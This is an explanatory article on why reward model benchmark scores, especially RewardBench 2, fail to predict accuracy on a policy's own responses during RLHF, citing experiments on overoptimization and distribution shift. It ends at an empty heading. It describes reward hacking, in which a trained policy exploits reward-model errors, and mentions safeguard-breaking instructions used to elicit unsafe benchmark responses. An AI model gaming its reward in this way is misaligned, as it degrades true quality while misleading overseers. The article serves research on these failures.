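# Why reward model benchmark scores may not carry over to the outputs of the policy being trained

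## What does a reward model benchmark test, and what does training ask of a reward model?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which stands in for a person's judgement of the response. Developers use reward models because training produces far more responses than people could read. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model, called the policy, learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with responses of known quality, on which developers compare reward models before they pick one. The benchmark's responses come from whichever models its makers sampled, whereas in training the reward model scores responses from the policy, which change as the policy learns.

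### Learning from pairs

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the three stages of standard RLHF. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example responses to produce the starting policy. This policy then generates pairs of responses to many prompts, annotators mark the response they prefer in each pair, and developers train the reward model on the marked pairs. Finally, they train the policy to generate responses that the reward model scores highly.

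In this textbook version, the reward model starts out well matched to the policy because the policy wrote the pairs. Practice often departs from this. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that developers can skip the second stage and use a publicly available reward model, which will usually have learned from other models' responses. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) adds that the labels may come from a prompted language model instead of a person. It also says that the reward model is usually a transformer that takes the prompt and the response as input, and its output at the final token is the reward.

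Scores and labels are linked by the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the formula gives every item a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $e^{r(x,y)}$, where $r$ is the reward, then

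$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to the response the annotator preferred and 0.5 to the other. The formula converts the difference of 1.5 into a predicted probability of 0.82 that the annotator would prefer the first response. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss over the dataset, which raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

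The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both would not change the result. A reward of 2.0 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

### Two ways to use the score

The simpler use is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system keeps the response with the highest score:

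$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r(x, y_i).$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling doesn't change the policy's weights, and the user sees only the response with the highest score. With $n = 16$, the order of the other fifteen responses doesn't affect the user, but a single bad response spoils the result if an inflated score ranks it first.

Policy gradient training does change the weights. At each step the policy samples responses to a batch of training prompts, the reward model scores them, and the update makes highly scored responses more probable. PPO, RLOO and GRPO are widely used versions of the method. All of them seek to maximise

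$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of training prompts, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy as it stands and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy. The second term is a penalty for drift. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) accordingly treats $\beta$ as a control on how far the new policy may stray.

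In practice the trainer subtracts the penalty from the reward of each response, which becomes $r(x,y) - \beta\,(\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$. If $\beta = 0.05$ and a response's log-probability has risen by 10 since training began, the penalty lowers its reward by 0.5. That rise makes the response some 22,000 times as probable as it was, but over 200 tokens it requires an average increase of only about 5% in the probability of each token. The penalty therefore slows the policy's drift but still allows a good deal of it.

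The expectation over $y \sim \pi_\theta$ matters most for benchmarking. The reward model scores responses from the current policy, and those responses change with every update. Late in a run, the reward model may be scoring responses that the starting policy would almost never have written.

### One definition, two accuracies

Benchmarks mostly report accuracy, the share of test items in which the reward model scores the better response highest. Razin and colleagues define accuracy for pairs of responses, assuming that human preferences reflect an unknown ground truth reward $r_G$. Let $c(x,y,y')$ equal 1 if the reward model puts the two responses in the same order as $r_G$ does, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average of $c$ over some distribution of response pairs, and then over prompts. A reward model's accuracy therefore depends on the distribution of pairs used to measure it.

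Two choices matter here. With the benchmark's prompts $B$ and its labelled pairs $D_B$, the definition gives

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{benchmark}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}\;\mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\} \sim D_B(x)}\big[c(x,y,y')\big],$$

and with the training prompts and pairs of responses sampled from the policy it gives

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\;\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[c(x,y,y')\big].$$

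A team that trains a policy depends on the reward model judging that policy's outputs accurately, but a leaderboard reports its accuracy on a benchmark's responses. Accuracy on the policy's outputs can change at every policy update, even though the reward model stays the same.

A hypothetical example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a reward model correctly orders 90% of pairs in which one response contains a plain error, but only 60% of pairs in which both responses are sound and one explains better. If 80% of a benchmark's pairs contain a plain error, the reward model scores 84% on it. If the policy rarely makes plain errors, so that only 20% of the pairs drawn from its outputs contain one, the same reward model orders 66% of the policy's pairs correctly.

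Even the second number is a simplification, because accuracy counts every mistake equally. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows algebraically that when a policy learns directly from labelled pairs, a wrong label shifts the update by an amount and in a direction that depend on the pair. Two reward models with the same error rate can therefore push a policy in different directions. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for its results but does not measure the effect. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are, which affects how fast a policy learns.

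### What RewardBench 2 contains

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, so a reward model that guesses gets half of the items right. The successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), is harder and has 1,865 prompts. Most of its items have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing gets only 25% of those right.

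| Domain | Prompts | Right response | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate, in the view of two language models | Contain factual errors, some of them made on instruction |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meets a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Break the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Correct, checked by hand | Incorrect |
| Safety | 450 | Declines, fully or in part, where it should | Comply where they should not |
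| Focus | 495 | Answers the prompt | Answer a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Incorrect answers |

Outside the Ties domain, an item counts as correct only if the right response gets the highest of the four scores. This is harder than ordering one pair. A reward model that ranked the right response above each of the three wrong ones 90% of the time, independently, would get 73% of the items right. In Ties, every correct answer must outscore every incorrect one, and part of the score depends on the size of the margins. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus. The best reward model in Malik and colleagues' results averaged 84.1, with 98.4 on Focus and 66.3 on precise instruction following.

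About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that real users asked chatbots. People wrote a few of the responses, and 20 models generated the rest, in a mix that varies by domain. The models include several sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the Allen Institute's Tulu 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version). Malik and colleagues chose a wide pool partly because they had found that reward models slightly favour responses from the model they were built on.

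The makers had to elicit many of the wrong responses artificially. Recent models handled the safety prompts properly so often that, to get enough bad responses, the makers used older and deliberately less guarded models and added instructions that break a model's safeguards. The off-topic responses in Focus came from prompts that a language model had rewritten. For some of the factuality items, the makers told models to insert subtle mistakes. When they compared ways of building the factuality domain, reward models had the most trouble with the version that contained only errors made without such instructions. This matters for training because the policy's errors are also of that kind.

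The test responses also come from older models. Epoch AI, a research group, merges many benchmarks into one capability scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top that scale, so both are more than 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a laboratory trains a model of that class, nearly all the responses in the benchmark are weaker than what its policy writes. For a university group training an 8-billion-parameter policy, some of the test responses may instead be stronger than the policy's, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them.

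### Prompts, responses and base models

Discussions of why benchmark scores fail to carry over often run together three different mismatches, which call for different remedies.

One difference is in the prompts. Razin and colleagues point out that policy gradient training applies the reward model only to prompts in the training set, whereas a benchmark uses its own. Under best-of-n, the relevant prompts are those the system receives in use. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on examples from the training set was a much better guide to which reward model would improve a policy most than accuracy on RewardBench 2. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the improvement. The paper concludes that reward models should be tested on prompts close to those used in training, which is easy to do because a team already has its training prompts.

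A benchmark's responses can differ from the policy's even when the prompts are identical. If a team measured accuracy on labeled answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to its own training prompts, it would still not know how well the reward model ranks the policy's answers. To find out, it would have to sample answers from the policy and have them labeled. Those labels would cover only the policy's answers at that point in training.

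The remaining mismatch is between the reward model and the policy. Developers normally build a reward model by retraining a language model to return a score, and that language model may or may not be closely related to the policy. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored well on the benchmark but gave poor results when used to train a policy that started from Tulu 3 8B SFT. Both starting models derive from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, so even fairly closely related models can be mismatched.

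Malik and colleagues call a reward model "on-policy" when it shares the policy's lineage, but most of the literature uses that term for responses sampled from the current policy. "Same-lineage" is a clearer term for the reward model. They also report that performance drops when the reward model's training prompts differ from the prompts used in PPO, a mismatch that does not involve the benchmark's prompts.

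Each mismatch can occur without the others. Testing a Llama-based reward model on a Tulu policy's responses to the policy's training prompts uses the right prompts and responses, but the reward model still has the wrong base model. A reward model built from the Tulu policy has the right base model, but RewardBench 2 tests it on different prompts and mostly on other models' responses.

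## Why can a reward model rank benchmark responses well and the policy's responses badly?

The same reward model can do well on a benchmark and badly on the policy's responses because its accuracy depends on which responses it has to compare. The damage from its mistakes also depends on whether they fall among the responses it scores highest. The examples below use invented numbers to illustrate each mechanism. Experiments are needed to determine how much accuracy real reward models lose.

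### The policy's pairs are harder to tell apart

Two hypothetical reward models, A and B, rank the responses in two kinds of pair. In a wide-gap pair, one response is plainly better, and in a narrow-gap pair, the two are close in quality. In this example, 80% of the benchmark's pairs have a wide gap, but only 10% of the policy's do.

| Invented example | Wide-gap pairs | Narrow-gap pairs | Benchmark | Policy's pairs |
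|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 95% | 60% | 88% | 63.5% |
| Reward model B | 90% | 70% | 86% | 72% |

A scores two points higher than B on the benchmark but 8.5 points lower on the policy's pairs. B is more accurate whenever narrow-gap pairs make up more than a third of the total. A team that knew both reward models' accuracy on each kind of pair could work out which is better for its own policy, but a single overall score doesn't show those accuracies.

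Benchmarks tend to have wide gaps in quality between responses, partly because their makers need labels they can trust. For the factuality domain of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which responses were accurate, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate response in each set of four. They discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, around 30% of the total. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many of the closest comparisons.

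A policy's responses to one prompt, by contrast, tend to be alike, and they become more alike as the policy improves. Malik and colleagues encountered this when choosing a policy for their best-of-16 experiments. They tried Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, but too many of the sixteen responses were correct for picking one to be a useful test of the reward model, so they used the weaker Tulu 3 8B SFT. When all sixteen responses are correct, a mistaken ranking also does less harm, so a fall in accuracy can make the problem look worse than it is.

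The kind of error matters as well as the size of the gap. Malik and colleagues found that reward models have the most trouble with natural errors, which are made without any instruction to err. This suggests that planted errors are easier to spot. Slightly more than half of the items in the finished factuality domain use planted errors, because natural errors alone would have given too few items. The factuality score therefore probably overstates how well a reward model will catch a policy's own errors, which are all natural.

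### Selection finds rare errors

Suppose that 1% of a policy's responses contain a fabricated citation, and the reward model scores every such response above every sound one but otherwise makes no mistakes. A random pair of responses contains exactly one flawed response about 2% of the time, so accuracy on random pairs is 98%. However, best-of-$n$ returns a flawed response whenever at least one of the $n$ samples is flawed, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$, or 15% at $n = 16$, 47% at $n = 64$ and 92% at $n = 256$. If none of the benchmark's source models fabricates citations, the reward model gets a perfect score on the benchmark.

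Policy gradient training can amplify the flaw further. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use the standard formula for the policy that maximises the reward minus the drift penalty:

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of a flawed response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A flaw that appeared in 1% of responses would then appear in 99.6%. The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and a real run reaches it only if the policy samples the flaw often enough to learn from it.

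Where a reward model's errors lie therefore matters more than how many it makes. Zhang and colleagues analyse reward models that rank some responses correctly and others in exactly the reverse order. Their formula can be applied to two reward models that each reverse half of the policy's responses, one the worse half and the other the better half. Both order 75% of random pairs correctly. Under strong optimisation, the first still leads the policy to its best responses. The second gives its top score to a response of median quality, so the policy's win rate against its starting version rises to about 63%, then falls back towards 50%. Zhang and colleagues also found that a reward model that ranks only the top 10% correctly soon comes close to the best achievable results. Their analysis assumes that the score depends only on true quality, so it leaves out errors caused by style or length.

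Gao, Schulman and Hilton had seen such a rise and fall years earlier in models of the GPT-3 generation, which they studied in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels were expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true human preference. It labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against the smaller models, using PPO and best-of-n with $n$ as high as 60,000. The gold score rose at first and later fell, a pattern they called overoptimization.

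For best-of-n, a simple curve fitted the gold score $R$, measured from the policy's starting level:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial rate of improvement and $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. On this curve, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL at which it peaks. For example, if quality peaked at $n = 19$, the response the reward model scores highest out of about 8,000 would be no better than one picked at random.

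In this experiment, selection alone was enough to cause the fall under best-of-n. The smaller reward models were trained on the policy's own responses, and best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so a mismatch between the policy and other source models can't explain the fall.

Simple random noise in the scores can't explain the decline in true quality either. If the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, a response that scores two points above average is, on average, one point better than average. Higher-scoring responses therefore still tend to be better. For this reason, Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to responses outside the range the reward model had learned from. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) attributes it to dependence between the errors and true quality.

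An example adapted from that paper shows how such dependence works. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exact except on middling responses, those within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors on those responses average zero, with a standard deviation of 2. Responses that score above 2 then have an average true quality of about 0.6, while those that score above 4 average only about 0.3. Very few responses have a true quality above 4, so nearly all that score that high are middling ones with a large positive error.

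Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a related result about what a test on the policy's own responses can guarantee. They measure a reward model's error on a prompt by its average squared error over the policy's responses:

$$\varepsilon^2(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\big[(r(x,y) - r_G(x,y))^2\big].$$

Regret is how much less true reward best-of-n earns than a better comparison policy. For any error level $\varepsilon$ up to $1/4$ and any sufficiently large $n$, there is a case in which regret is at least on the order of $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. In this case, the errors are on responses that the policy rarely gives, which best-of-n starts to sample as $n$ grows. A low average error therefore does not guarantee low regret, even when it is measured on responses from the same policy that best-of-n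 samples from.

This worst-case result proves that bad cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. Huang and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of $n$ keeps regret small when the error is small, provided the policy gives good responses often enough. In practice, a team may not know how large $n$ can safely be, and the limit can differ from prompt to prompt. Huang and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall as $n$ increased on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

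More training data extends the safe range, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the policy's permitted KL from its starting point. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and, in the paper's simplified model, give no information about any others, so no method can do better than finding the best labelled response. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises $\log M$ by only 4.6.

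Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons between responses from a single policy. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. A benchmark score does not show this limit, because a benchmark applies no optimisation pressure.

### Cues that work on the benchmark and fail on the policy

A reward model can also score well by relying on a feature that only correlates with quality. Suppose it always gives the longer response the higher score. If the longer response is better in 80% of a benchmark's pairs, this reward model scores 80%. If all of the policy's responses are already thorough, the longer one may be better only half of the time, and the same rule does no better than chance. Once the policy learns to pad its responses, accuracy can fall below 50%. Gao and colleagues reported that, in other experiments,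 optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) formally splits the reward into true acceptability and a spurious component. If the two are related differently in use than in the preference data, optimisation can favour responses with a high spurious component and low acceptability. The paper gives an example in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looks predictive in training.

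How much a reward model depends on surface cues is partly a matter of its design. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs that can share the same starting model, training pairs and loss. An explicit reward model has an extra output layer, which computes the score from the language model's hidden representation of the response, a list of numbers that encodes much of its meaning. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score is

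$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

which measures how much more probable the response has become since training began. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF, trains a language model that doubles as an implicit reward model.

Explicit and implicit reward models learn differently from the same preference pair. Training an explicit reward model to score a response higher also raises the scores of responses with similar hidden representations, whatever their wording. Training an implicit reward model raises the probability of the response's particular tokens, which leaves less probability for other tokens. Making "Certainly" more likely as an opening word can make "Yes" less likely, so a paraphrase of a good response may lose reward.

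Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this in a heavily simplified setting, where each response is a single token, the hidden representations stay fixed and both kinds of reward model can fit the training data perfectly. The implicit reward model's accuracy on unseen responses then stays at exactly 50%, while the explicit one can still rank them correctly if the hidden representations separate good responses from bad.

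They then ran a small experiment with realistic responses. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the researchers wrote four agreeing responses, marked as preferred, and four disagreeing ones. The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly. This is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed their scores for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

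Larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of reward models learned from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and the other from RewardMATH, a math dataset.

| Training data | Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
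| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset, held out | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit and implicit designs look equally good on held-out RewardMATH items, but on another set of mathematics responses the explicit design is nearly perfect and the implicit design barely beats guessing. The explicit design does not always generalize better, though. It lost almost nine points when only the wording or language of the chat responses changed, and the implicit design did better when models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code. GPT-4.1 wrote the paraphrases and translations, so the drop shows sensitivity to wording in general but does not measure accuracy on a policy's responses.

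Reward models slightly prefer responses from their own base model, so which model wrote a response could be another misleading cue. This preference can raise or lower the reward model's score on a benchmark that mixes responses from different models, but it should largely cancel out when one policy writes both responses in a pair.

Mixing responses from different models may have little effect on benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues built factuality items with all four responses from the same model and found no clear difference in difficulty from items that mixed models. Reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. This is evidence against a large effect, at least for factuality and within one pool of models.

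### Training changes the responses

Even a reward model that fits the starting policy's responses as well as possible can fail later in training. Suppose true quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, but the reward model can represent only a straight-line relation between length and reward. The starting policy writes between 100 and 200 words, and the best line for that range slopes upwards and ranks every pair correctly. Training then lengthens the responses to between 350 and 450 words, where the same line ranks every pair wrongly. A line fitted to the new responses would slope downwards, but no single line ranks the responses in both ranges correctly.

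Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the general argument. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward model settings with the lowest possible loss on the starting policy's responses, and $\theta^*$ the settings with the lowest loss on the responses of the policy after some updates, $\pi_i$. By definition,

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^*),$$

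and the two sides are typically equal only before the first update. Unlimited data from the starting policy would not close the gap. The argument depends on the reward model being unable to represent human preferences exactly, as in the straight-line example. Ackermann and colleagues consider this the normal case.

How far a test on the starting policy can vouch for a later one depends on how much the two overlap. Huang and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient,

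$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right],$$

the average factor by which the new policy's responses have become more probable. The average error on the new policy's responses can be as large as $\sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}$. Suppose the typical error $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 on the starting policy. If the new policy gives only responses that used to make up 1% of the total, then $C^{\pi} = 100$ and the error could reach 0.1. If its responses have become 22,000 times as probable, the error could reach about 1.5, which is larger than most differences a reward model needs to detect. These are upper limits, and the actual error may be much smaller.

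One remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old labelled pairs while giving more weight to those the new policy would be likely to write. Ackermann and colleagues weight each pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_1|x)\,\pi_i(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}.$$

This needs no new labels, but it works less well the further the policy has moved, because a few pairs then get most of the weight and the old data may contain hardly any responses like the new ones.

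Fresh labels avoid that difficulty. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of dividing a run into $k$ stages, with a new reward model for each. Under simplifying assumptions, the final gold score rises in proportion to $\log k$. The new reward models reduce the losses from drift but not those from ordinary noise. They extrapolated this estimate from single-stage runs and did not test it.

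Some evidence suggests that a reward model's scores become less informative as training proceeds. *MetaRM* (2024) reports that the differences between a reward model's scores for pairs of the policy's responses varied less as the policy trained. The paper interprets this as a failure to tell the responses apart, but the responses may also have become more similar.

### What a test on the starting policy would catch

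Suppose a team samples 500 pairs of responses from its starting policy, on its own training prompts, and has people label them. This test would show the difference between reward models A and B, because their accuracies of 63.5% and 72% are 8.5 points apart and the margin of sampling error on each is about four points. It would also show any surface cue that already fails to track quality in the starting policy's responses, and the errors in those responses would be natural rather than planted.

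Rare flaws are harder to detect. If 1% of responses contain fabricated citations, a test of 1,000 responses will include about ten with this flaw. A reward model that misjudges all ten would still score around 98%, and the team would probably consider that excellent unless somebody read the mistakes. A flaw that occurs once in 10,000 responses has only a 10% chance of appearing in the test. A training run that samples a million responses will produce it about 100 times and reinforce it each time.

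Accuracy on random pairs may still help somewhat in predicting the results of selection. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs from the policy would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data. They found what they called weak evidence for this in a comparison at $n = 1000$.

The test can't reveal failures that appear only after the policy has changed. In the length example, the reward model scores 100% on the starting policy's responses, and none of them is long enough for the rule to fail. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that overoptimization is hard to detect during training without labelled responses from the regions the policy is exploring. It suggests monitoring how far the policy has drifted in KL, or how much several reward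 models disagree about its responses, as partial substitutes.

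## How much accuracy is lost when the responses come from the policy?

Measuring the loss directly requires holding the reward model and the prompts fixed and changing only the source of the responses, as Razin and colleagues did in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. One of their reward models, trained only on other models' responses, correctly ordered 76.2% of pairs of such responses but only 58.7% of pairs that the policy wrote. Guessing gets 50%, so the reward model lost about two-thirds of its advantage over chance.

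### The Pythia experiment

The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model that the researchers first fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of instruction following. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, where other language models had written the responses. ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, served as the gold reward model. It labelled both the UltraFeedback pairs and the policy's pairs, so both accuracies measure agreement with ArmoRM's labels.

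Razin and colleagues set aside about 33,000 prompts for training reward models and 8,000 for training the policy. They built five training sets for the reward models, replacing the UltraFeedback response pairs with pairs sampled from the policy for none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the prompts. All five reward models started from the fine-tuned policy's weights, so a mismatch of base models can't explain the results. They tested the reward models on 500 of the policy's training prompts, once with the UltraFeedback responses and once with ten responses per prompt sampled from the policy.

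| Training prompts with the policy's own pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | −17.5 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | −13.8 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | −11.8 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | −7.6 |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | +3.0 |

The two accuracies rank the reward models in nearly opposite orders. A team choosing by UltraFeedback accuracy would pick the reward model that is least accurate on the policy's responses. With one UltraFeedback pair per prompt, the margin of sampling error in that column is nearly four points, so the order of the top four is uncertain. The 13-point gap between the first and last rows is much too large to be noise.

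The reversal probably occurs because UltraFeedback has more pairs with a wide gap in quality, often between a stronger model's response and a weaker one's, while two samples from Pythia are usually close in quality. A reward model trained only on Pythia's responses may have learned some of the finer differences between them, but its training data included few responses that were much better. The experiment did not test this explanation.

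Testing each reward model on the kind of pair it was trained on separates the 17.5-point loss into two parts. The reward model trained on UltraFeedback gets 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs right, while the one trained on the policy's pairs gets only 66.0% of the policy's pairs right. This 10.2-point difference suggests that the policy's pairs are harder to order. The UltraFeedback model gets only 58.7% of the policy's pairs right, 7.3 points below the 66.0%, because it learned from other models' responses. Better-matched training data of the same size would recover only those 7.3 points.

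Developers can train on a mix of both sources. The reward model trained with 75% policy pairs came within half a point of the best accuracy on the policy's responses, and it scored ten points higher on UltraFeedback than the one trained on policy pairs alone. Even a 25% share of policy pairs recovered 2.9 of the 7.3 points and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback by less than one point.

In three repeats with the smaller Pythia-1B, the reward model trained only on the policy's pairs was again the most accurate on the policy's responses and the least accurate on UltraFeedback. With the original fine-tuning data and ArmoRM as judge, the accuracy of the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback fell from 74.6% on UltraFeedback to 55.3% on the policy's responses. Another repeat used a policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback's preferred responses, which should have made the policy's own responses more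 like the dataset's. The UltraFeedback-trained reward model's accuracy still fell from 75.4% to 56.7%, so this fine-tuning was not enough to make the benchmark accuracy carry over.

The researchers then trained policies with these reward models. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and the true quality of its responses suffers. Low accuracy may not be the only cause, because in the main experiment the same reward models also gave the policy's responses scores that were closer together, which slows learning.

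Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained reward models for a newer policy, Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained one on pairs of the policy's own responses and another on pairs from Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 labelled both sets. The policy's win rate was 26.8% when trained with the first reward model and 22.4% with the second. Its scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, were 0.304 and 0.280. A reward model trained on both kinds of pair raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score almost unchanged at 0.303. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned from Gemini's responses to favour superficial features that appeal to the judge, which was also GPT-4.1. The experiment compares trained policies rather than the accuracy of the reward models, so it supports the Pythia result only indirectly.

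### Public reward models lose less, but unequally

Most teams that pick a reward model from a leaderboard choose among finished public models, which have usually been trained on much larger and more varied datasets than the five above. Razin and colleagues tested four of these public models on responses from six policies, all Pythia or Llama 3.2 models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. ArmoRM was again the gold reward model. The averages below give each policy equal weight.

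| Reward model | RewardBench score | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Average accuracy on six policies | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 83.8% | 73.9% | 70.0–76.3% |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 80.2% | 72.0% | 70.0–73.6% |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 86.0% | 73.7% | 70.5–75.6% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 80.0% | 65.5% | 63.9–67.6% |

Every reward model lost accuracy on every policy's responses, with average losses from about 8 to 14.5 points. The two Gemma-based reward models had nearly the same accuracy on UltraFeedback, so those scores alone could not have predicted that GRM-Gemma-2-2B would be 4 to 8 points more accurate on the policies' responses.

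The reward models' order did not reverse, however. RM-Gemma-2B came last on UltraFeedback, on RewardBench and on all six policies, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was at or near the top throughout. The complete reversal in the Pythia experiment came from reward models deliberately trained on different sources. Among public reward models, accuracy on other models' responses may still identify a weak one but not separate the better ones.

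These results also give a rough indication of whether accuracy depends on the strength of the model that writes the responses. If stronger policies wrote harder pairs, accuracy should fall as the policies grow. Average accuracy across the four reward models rose from 68.6% on Pythia-1B to 71.0% on Pythia-2.8B, and from 71.7% to 73.2% between the two sizes of Llama 3.2 that the researchers fine-tuned. It fell from 72.2% to 71.0% between the two sizes that Meta had tuned to follow instructions. There is no consistent trend, but size is an imperfect measure of strength, and all six policies are far weaker than the models that laboratories now train. The question remains open for policies stronger than the models that wrote a reward model's training data.

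### What people say about the policy's responses

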